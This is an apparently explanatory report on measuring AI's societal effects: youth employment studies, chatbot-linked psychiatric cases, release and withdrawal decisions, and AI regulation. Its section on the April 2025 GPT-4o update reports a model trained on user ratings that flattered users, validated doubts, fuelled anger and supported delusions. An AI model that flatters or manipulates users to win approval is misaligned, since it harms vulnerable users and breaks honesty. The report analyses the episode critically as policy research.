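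In *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, Tucker (2026) finds that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed combinations of industry and state fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Tucker estimates that changes in monetary policy might explain up to a quarter of the relative decline.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether the same pattern had appeared in recessions before generative AI existed. They used a triple difference. For each age group, they subtracted the change in employment in other industries from the change in exposed ones, and then subtracted the older workers' result from the young workers'. This removes anything that affects young and older workers in exposed industries equally. The table gives changes in employment in 21 states, in log points, which are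 close to percentages when changes are small.

| | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | Late 2022 to end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–24, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Aged 22–24, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
| Aged 35–44, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Aged 35–44, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| Triple difference | −16.8 | −19.3 | −17.8 |

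The three results in the last row are about the same size, so a gap of this kind is not by itself a sign of AI. But the gap is larger than ordinary variation, since the triple difference nearly always lay between −8.4 and +8.3 in 30 overlapping three-year windows from calmer times. The recent episode also differs from the two recessions, because older workers in exposed industries lost jobs then and apparently did not this time, although that estimate is imprecise. AI could be the reason only the young workers experienced something like a recession, but so could remote work, which makes beginners harder to train.

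Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. This is compatible with the payroll data if graduates who cannot become programmers or accountants take other work. They would count as employed even if they earned and learned less than they had hoped, so an assessor should also track their pay and occupations.

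Together, these studies make it likely that young Americans have found it harder to get into occupations exposed to AI since 2022. It is uncertain how much harder it has become and how much of the change is due to AI. Interest rates probably explain some of the early decline, but that explanation becomes less convincing with each year that the gap widens.

### Searching psychiatric records

Labour statistics record everyone with a job, but researchers who study mental illness have to start from what clinicians wrote down. Olsen and colleagues, from Søren Østergaard's research group, found their 38 Danish patients by searching psychiatric notes for mentions of chatbots. To turn that number into a rate, researchers would need to know how many patients used chatbots and what share of the harmful cases clinicians noted.

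The 38 patients are consistent with very different rates. If 30,000 patients used chatbots and clinicians noted every case, the rate among those patients would be 38/30,000, or about 0.13%. If only 10,000 patients used them and clinicians noted one case in ten, the rate would be 3.8%, or 30 times as high. Companies' estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis do not help narrow this range, because they do not show which users became patients.

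The search also lacks a comparison group. Suppose 2% of psychiatric patients get worse in any month. Of 10,000 who use chatbots, 200 would get worse each month even if chatbots had no effect, and some of them would have talked to a chatbot about their delusions beforehand. People with psychosis have long built delusions around whatever technology was current, such as radio and television. A clinician who reads the transcript cannot tell whether the patient would have had delusions about something else without the chatbot.

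Hospital statistics could not easily confirm a harm of this size. The 38 cases span nearly three years, or about 13 a year. If a region has 1,000 first admissions for psychosis a year, chance will usually move that number by up to 62 in either direction, so an extra 13 would not be noticeable. In a country with 5,000 such admissions, a 5% rise would be 250 cases, which is more than chance would usually produce. Researchers would still have to separate that rise from the effects of changes in drug use or in how doctors diagnose psychosis.

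Comparing age groups would not solve this. Young people probably use chatbots more, but their mental health was already changing differently from older people's, so the parallel-trends assumption would be hard to defend.

The Danish labour study suggests a better method. Statistics Denmark can send a survey to residents' official digital mailboxes and link the answers to national registers. Researchers could ask a large random sample when they began using chatbots and how heavily they use them, then follow their hospital records. The survey would identify who used chatbots, so researchers would not need clinics to have recorded it, whereas the FDA's Sentinel system relies on records of prescriptions and vaccinations.

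Such a study would give separate rates for users and non-users. Like a trial, it would need about 23,500 people in each group to detect a doubling from 1 to 2 admissions per 1,000. It would also have to account for people who turn to a chatbot because they are already becoming ill. Comparing each user's health before and after they started would remove the effect of lasting differences between people, but not the effect of an illness that had already begun. Researchers could look for early signs of illness, such as new prescriptions or doctor's visits, in the months before first use.

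### Checks on a doubtful result

Many labour studies infer workers' exposure to AI from their job titles. ADP's records lack a title for about 30% of employees, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues fill in what they can from the same person's other months. Even a correct title shows only what AI could do in that occupation, not what the employer uses it for. Random errors in sorting workers by exposure make the measured difference between groups too small. If researchers divide workers into two equal groups and a fifth of each belongs in the other, a true difference of −10 would appear as −6. But if large, fast-changing firms use more fashionable titles, the errors are not random and could just as easily exaggerate the effect.

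Repeating an analysis with several exposure measures helps less than it seems if they all score occupations rather than individual workers. The payroll result holds under five alternative measures, but each gives everyone in the same job the same score. The Danish study avoids this problem by asking people what they use, though its results depend on honest answers and on who replies. About 25,000 of the 115,000 workers invited gave complete answers.

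A result should also hold up under reasonable changes to the calculation. Using a monthly US household survey, Meng and Chen found a relative decline in employment of 12.7 log points for young workers when they added up national employment. When they gave each combination of occupation, state and month equal weight, the decline shrank to 2.0 log points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The two calculations measure different things, since the first gives more weight to large occupations, but a reader who saw only one would get a misleading impression.

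Exposed industries also tend to belong to the same few sectors, so a study of hundreds of industries may contain much less independent evidence than it appears to. Meng and Chen tested this by shuffling the exposure labels 999 times. When they shuffled across all industries, a triple difference as large as the real one almost never occurred (p = 0.002). When they shuffled only within broad sectors, it occurred about 12% of the time. The result might therefore be due to something else that happened to finance or information companies.

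As in trials, testing many outcomes raises the risk of a false alarm. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated the effect on earnings separately in 11 occupations and found no significant result, although chance alone could easily have produced one. Meng and Chen mark most of their comparisons as exploratory because they chose those comparisons after seeing the main results.

The most revealing check is often to look for an effect where AI could not have caused one. Iscenko and Curto Millet did this for early 2020, when advertisements for AI-exposed jobs fell more than those for other jobs, though no company could have been replacing staff with ChatGPT. Exposed occupations evidently react differently to economic shocks. Employment in exposed jobs, by contrast, rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs by mid-2020, then lost that lead by late 2022. An assessor who started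 the comparison at the peak would mistake the return to normal for harm from AI.

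## Deciding whether to release, restrict or withdraw a system

People deciding whether a system stays in use rarely have one conclusive study. The health service might have hospital records, an audit, a few complaints and its supplier's test results, and these may conflict. Waiting for better evidence doesn't avoid the choice, because callers keep using the chatbot in the meantime.

### Weighing mixed evidence

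Medical reviewers often use a framework called GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the grade if a study is biased or imprecise, conflicts with other studies, or covers different people or outcomes from those that matter. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (Bürger, Besouw and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 29 researchers proposed a similar tool for medical AI, with a traffic-light signal for readiness. The signal is convenient for busy hospitals, but managers also need to know the reasons behind the grade.

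The health service's evidence after a year might look like this:

| Evidence | Result | Main weakness | Certainty about harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch in randomly ordered districts | 24% of appendicitis patients had a rupture with the chatbot, 20% without | Too few patients to rule out chance | Moderate |
| Auditor's calls with invented symptoms | The chatbot told 12 of 100 callers with appendicitis to wait, and nurses told 4 of 100 | Actors are not patients | Moderate |
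| Reports from callers and doctors | Nine ruptures after advice to wait | No comparison group | Low |
| Supplier's benchmark | 96% of answers correct | No real callers, and the supplier chose the questions | Very low |

The benchmark doesn't contradict the other results, because it measures answers and not what happens to callers.

Agreement between methods is most informative when they have different weaknesses. Suppose the service initially put the chance that the chatbot delays care at 20%, or odds of 0.25. The district comparison and the auditor's calls each gave a result that is three times as likely if the chatbot delays care as if it does not. If their errors are independent, the odds become 0.25 × 3 × 3 = 2.25, a probability of 69%. If both results came from the same faulty list of callers, the second might add nothing to the first, which would leave the probability at 43%.

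The service also has to compare the chatbot with what callers would use instead. Say that serious harm follows 8 in 10,000 calls to the chatbot, 5 in 10,000 calls to a nurse, 12 in 10,000 requests to a general-purpose chatbot and 10 in 10,000 cases where people get no advice. If the service withdrew its chatbot, nurses could take 40% of the callers. Another 40% would ask a general-purpose chatbot and 20% would get no advice. The rate would then be

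0.4 × 5 + 0.4 × 12 + 0.2 × 10 = 8.8 per 10,000

Withdrawal would slightly increase harm, even though the chatbot is worse than a nurse. Restricting the chatbot could work better. If callers with abdominal pain make up a tenth of callers but half of the harm, or 4 of the 8 cases, and nurses taking those calls reduced the 4 cases to 1.5, the total would fall to 5.5.

How sure the service should be before it acts depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the chatbot is harmful, H the harm from leaving a harmful system alone, and C the harm from acting against a safe one. Acting is better on average if pH is greater than (1 − p)C, or

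p > C / (C + H)

If failing to restrict a harmful system is nine times as bad as restricting a safe one, the service should act once the probability that the system is harmful exceeds 10%. Sending some callers to nurses is cheap and easy to reverse, so a fairly weak suspicion can justify it. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the decision would depend on whether the two findings are independent.

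The service has four main responses:

| Response | When it suits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Users can recognise the danger and avoid it | People ignore it, as doctors did when a new label advised against long-term use of high-dose Vioxx |
| Restriction | One use or group accounts for much of the harm | Users get round it, or it shuts out people who benefit |
| Redesign | Engineers know which feature causes the harm | The change causes a new problem |
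| Withdrawal | Harm exceeds benefit and no narrower measure would work in time | Users move to something worse |

The service can combine them, for instance by restricting the chatbot while engineers redesign it.

### Staged release and stopping rules

A developer can limit the damage from a bad decision by releasing a system to a few people first. The table shows what a developer could detect in each month-long stage of releasing the chatbot from the earlier example, which seriously injures one user in a million each month.

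| Users in the stage | Expected injuries | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 100 million | 100 | Practically certain |

The early stages would catch a fault that affected one user in 500, but they would probably miss this harm. Like other short trials with individual users, they would also miss harms that develop slowly or appear only once nearly everyone uses the system. A developer worried about slow harms should keep following the first users, along with a randomly chosen comparison group that gets the system later.

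As in an impact assessment, the developer should decide in advance which outcome to measure, what result will stop the release, who will make that call and how they will restore the old version. The stopping rule has to account for repeated checks. If a system is harmless and analysts run an ordinary 5% test at four equally spaced points as data accumulate, they have about a 13% chance of a false alarm. A threshold of about 1.8% at each check brings the overall chance back to 5%. When the harm is severe, the developer may reasonably accept more false alarms to stop sooner.

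### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained, approved and then withdrew a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI had tested the update on a small group of users before releasing it widely, but measured the wrong outcome.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to write the kinds of reply that are rated highly. The ratings combine several signals, such as whether a reply is correct and whether users like it. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In an early assessment, OpenAI judged that together the changes had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting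 sycophancy.

Four kinds of check preceded the launch:

| Check | What OpenAI found or examined |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (standard sets of test questions) | Results generally looked good, including those on behaviour |
| Safety evaluations | They focused mostly on malicious users, with some high-stakes topics such as suicide |
| A/B test (a comparison of versions among a small number of users) | Users seemed to like the new version |
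| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off |

None of the tests OpenAI ran before launching the update measured sycophancy. It had researchers studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI had not told its expert testers to look for sycophancy either, and some of them were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable figures, and it launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well.

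The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of excessive praise, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the model also supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI says the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

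The update also broke OpenAI's own Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that the spec has a section against sycophancy (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had no launch test for this requirement.

By GRADE's standards, the A/B test was strong evidence that users liked the update but poor evidence that it was good for them. The expert testers' impressions were imprecise, but they were about the behaviour that turned out to matter. Delaying the release by a week or two to test for sycophancy would have done little harm. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even one harmful outcome per 100,000 users would have meant 5,000 people. OpenAI published no estimate of how many were actually harmed.

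OpenAI then promised to treat behavioural problems, including those of personality and deception, as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and A/B tests looked good. It also planned tests for sycophancy and, for some updates, an earlier trial with volunteers. These changes are sensible, but the company still sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it.

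### The case for drug-style approval

Advocates of drug-style approval want somebody outside the company to decide whether to release, restrict or withdraw a system. For *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, interviewed 20 experts and compared foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products are built on, with the FDA's highest-risk class of medical device. It found that the models were at least as complex as the devices and more novel, and that their risks could be just as severe.

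One proposal would require approval before a foundation model goes on the market. The developer would have to prove that the model is safe, and outside auditors would examine it. In high-risk areas, a product built on the model would need further approval. Developers and hosts would have to restrict, suspend or retire a model that proved harmful.

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency, but it gives two arguments for requiring approval before release. The first is that approval produces knowledge. The report cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's observation that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. The second is that a regulator has the most power before a product goes on sale, when the company needs its permission. AI Now also wants developers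 to supply evidence of benefit, because nobody can judge whether a system's harms are worth accepting without knowing its benefits.

Hill's *Adaptive Trust Infrastructures for AI* proposes a less demanding option, a public registry called "AI ClinicalTrials.gov" after the US registry of medical trials. Organisations would register new AI products and major updates and assess their psychological, ethical and societal effects before release. The assessments could be small pilots, simulations or longer studies, and high-risk systems would have to meet thresholds set in advance. Even without the thresholds, a registry would make it harder to hide an unwelcome result, as New York employers could by commissioning bias audits and not publishing them. But it would need a rule for deciding which updates are major. OpenAI, for example, expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle and did not announce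 it in advance.

### Objections and replies

A general-purpose chatbot, unlike a drug, has no single use to approve. AI Now agrees that this may make approving base models unworkable, because nobody can list every possible harm in advance. It proposes approving applications instead, since a regulator can check whether a product is safe and effective for a stated purpose. The Ada Lovelace Institute would similarly have existing agencies approve uses in their own sectors, alongside its gate for the underlying model. A health regulator could then approve the health service's chatbot for advising callers without assessing the model's unrelated uses. But people will still take medical questions to general-purpose chatbots that nobody has approved for the purpose. If approval made specialised products scarce, more people might do so.

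AI systems also change too often for a long review of each version. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends that developers document planned and foreseeable changes as part of the first risk assessment. A regulator could go further and agree in advance which changes a developer may make and which tests every new version must pass, and require a new review for anything else. Whether a change counts as minor should depend on test results, because OpenAI's own expectations about GPT-4o were wrong.

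Effects on people who never use a system are harder to deal with. AI Now distinguishes a system's users, such as an employer that buys a hiring tool, from its subjects, such as the applicants the tool scores. An approval process can require trials that measure outcomes for subjects, but not proof of what will happen to a labour market once most employers have bought the tool. AI Now suggests that financial regulation, which deals with risks to the whole financial system, may be a better model. The Ada Lovelace Institute accepts that FDA-style review covers a limited range of risks and may need stronger monitoring after sale.

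Delaying a release also has drawbacks. AI Now quotes Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who call licensing and similar proposals a recipe for "technological stagnation". The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that expensive compliance could favour large companies. Whether a review is worth the delay depends on how many harmful products it catches and how quickly monitoring would have caught them anyway. Suppose that of every ten new medical AI products, nine each prevent 100 serious injuries a year and one causes 500. Holding all ten back for a year-long review means that 900 injuries the good products would have prevented still happen. If the harmful product would otherwise have stayed on sale for two years, a review that always catches it prevents 1,000 injuries, slightly more than the delay allows. If monitoring would have removed the product after six months, the review prevents only 250 and does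 more harm than good. A review that misses half of the harmful products also does more harm than good, even if those products would otherwise have stayed on sale for two years.

This is why good surveillance after sale matters so much. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, from the Paragon Health Institute, a US health-policy organisation, proposes concentrating it on AI medical devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients. Where a device's results may drift as it takes in new data, the manufacturer's original test would be repeated at intervals that lengthen while the device remains stable. For devices that are unpredictable by design, such as those built on language models, hospitals would record errors and poor outcomes and compare totals through a shared registry. Manufacturers and hospitals would take part voluntarily, partly to reduce their legal risk.

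This would cost less than a second full review, and a registry could show that a device works well in one hospital and badly in another. But repeating the original test cannot reveal faults that the test didn't cover, and the hospitals with the worst results may be the least willing to join. The proposal keeps the FDA's existing review before sale and is only an argument against extending it. Chatbots that are not medical devices have no such review to rely on.

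Williams and Scurrell (*The Watchtower Imperative*, 2026) want outside evaluation both before and after release, because fixed tests of a model's replies miss harms that build up over months. They also cite a finding that only 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment, which suggests that voluntary monitoring is a weak substitute for a legal requirement to monitor.

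Requiring approval for each use seems justified for narrow, high-stakes products such as a medical advice line, because a regulator can specify which outcome to measure and what to compare the product with. Staged release with compulsory monitoring is more practical for general-purpose chatbots, provided that a regulator can see the data and stop the release.

### The law in December 2026

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, a provider must systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to evaluate whether it still complies with the Act. The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks. A hiring tool's provider would have to watch for discrimination, but would not have to study whether such tools make it harder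 for young people in general to find work.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed its main rules for high-risk systems.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans, including a template |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring |
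| 2 August 2028 | Rules for AI in regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Other high-risk systems already on the market before the rules apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore avoid the rules for years by not making significant design changes to an old product. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the Commission no longer has to issue a binding template for monitoring plans, although providers must still have a monitoring system and a plan.

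Lawyers could argue about when Article 72 starts to apply, because the postponement names only the first three sections of Chapter III and Article 72 is in a different chapter. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* accordingly treats monitoring as compulsory since 2 August 2026 for some AI in regulated products. But like the Act's incident-reporting duty, the monitoring duty will probably have little practical effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply.

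One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, notes that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and argues that the amendment mainly bought time. Someone who thinks the Act is too weak could also object that the amendment mainly bought time.

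The amendment may do more to address societal harm by changing who supervises some AI systems. It puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of those that are part of, or qualify as, very large platforms or search engines. The Office will start from the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires, which cover societal harms, and can order a system's withdrawal.

The United States has no comparable federal law. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the bills had reached the House floor. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three major proposals as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in force.

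Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get the regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harm to third parties. A White House task force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

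The MONITOR Act's timing resembles that of drug approval, but its subject differs. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three bills aim to stop dangerous models, and none requires measuring effects on jobs, learning or mental health. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act called specifically for assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

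### Who has to prove what

| Arrangement | Who must act or prove something | Evidence on societal effects |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-style approval | The developer proves safety, and ideally benefit, before sale | Limited, because many effects appear only after wide use |
| Hill's registry | The developer registers and assesses effects before release | Required |
| Article 72 | The provider monitors whether its system still complies | Not required beyond the system's own performance |
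| Digital Services Act | The platform assesses and reduces its risks every year | Required |
| MONITOR Act | The developer obtains approval before release | Focus on dangerous models |
| FRONTIER Act and SAFE AI Act | The regulator evaluates models and can block dangerous ones | Focus on dangerous models |

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a trial finds that a companion chatbot multiplies the risk of depression by 1.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 1.9. If the developer has to show that the increase is no more than 20%, the developer fails because the upper limit is above 1.2, and the chatbot stays off the market. But a regulator who has to show that the chatbot raises the risk at all also fails, because the lower limit is below 1, and the chatbot stays on sale.

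The rule also affects who pays for better evidence. A developer that needs approval has a reason to run a larger trial. Even if its chatbot had no effect on depression, the trial would have to be about four times as large to have a 50% chance of meeting the 20% limit. A developer that can sell without approval has little reason to run the trial, since the result could only cause it trouble.

Keeping a good product off the market harms the people it would have helped, who seldom know what they missed, while leaving a harmful one on sale harms its users and sometimes other people. Public pressure may correct the second mistake if the harm is a rare and striking injury, but not if it is a small rise in depression.

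A law could shift the burden of proof to the company as a product's use grows. The company might need only a registered plan and a stopping rule for a new product with a few thousand users, but to keep expanding one with tens of millions, it would have to produce evidence on users' health or learning. The Digital Services Act already works partly this way, since its strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms and search engines.
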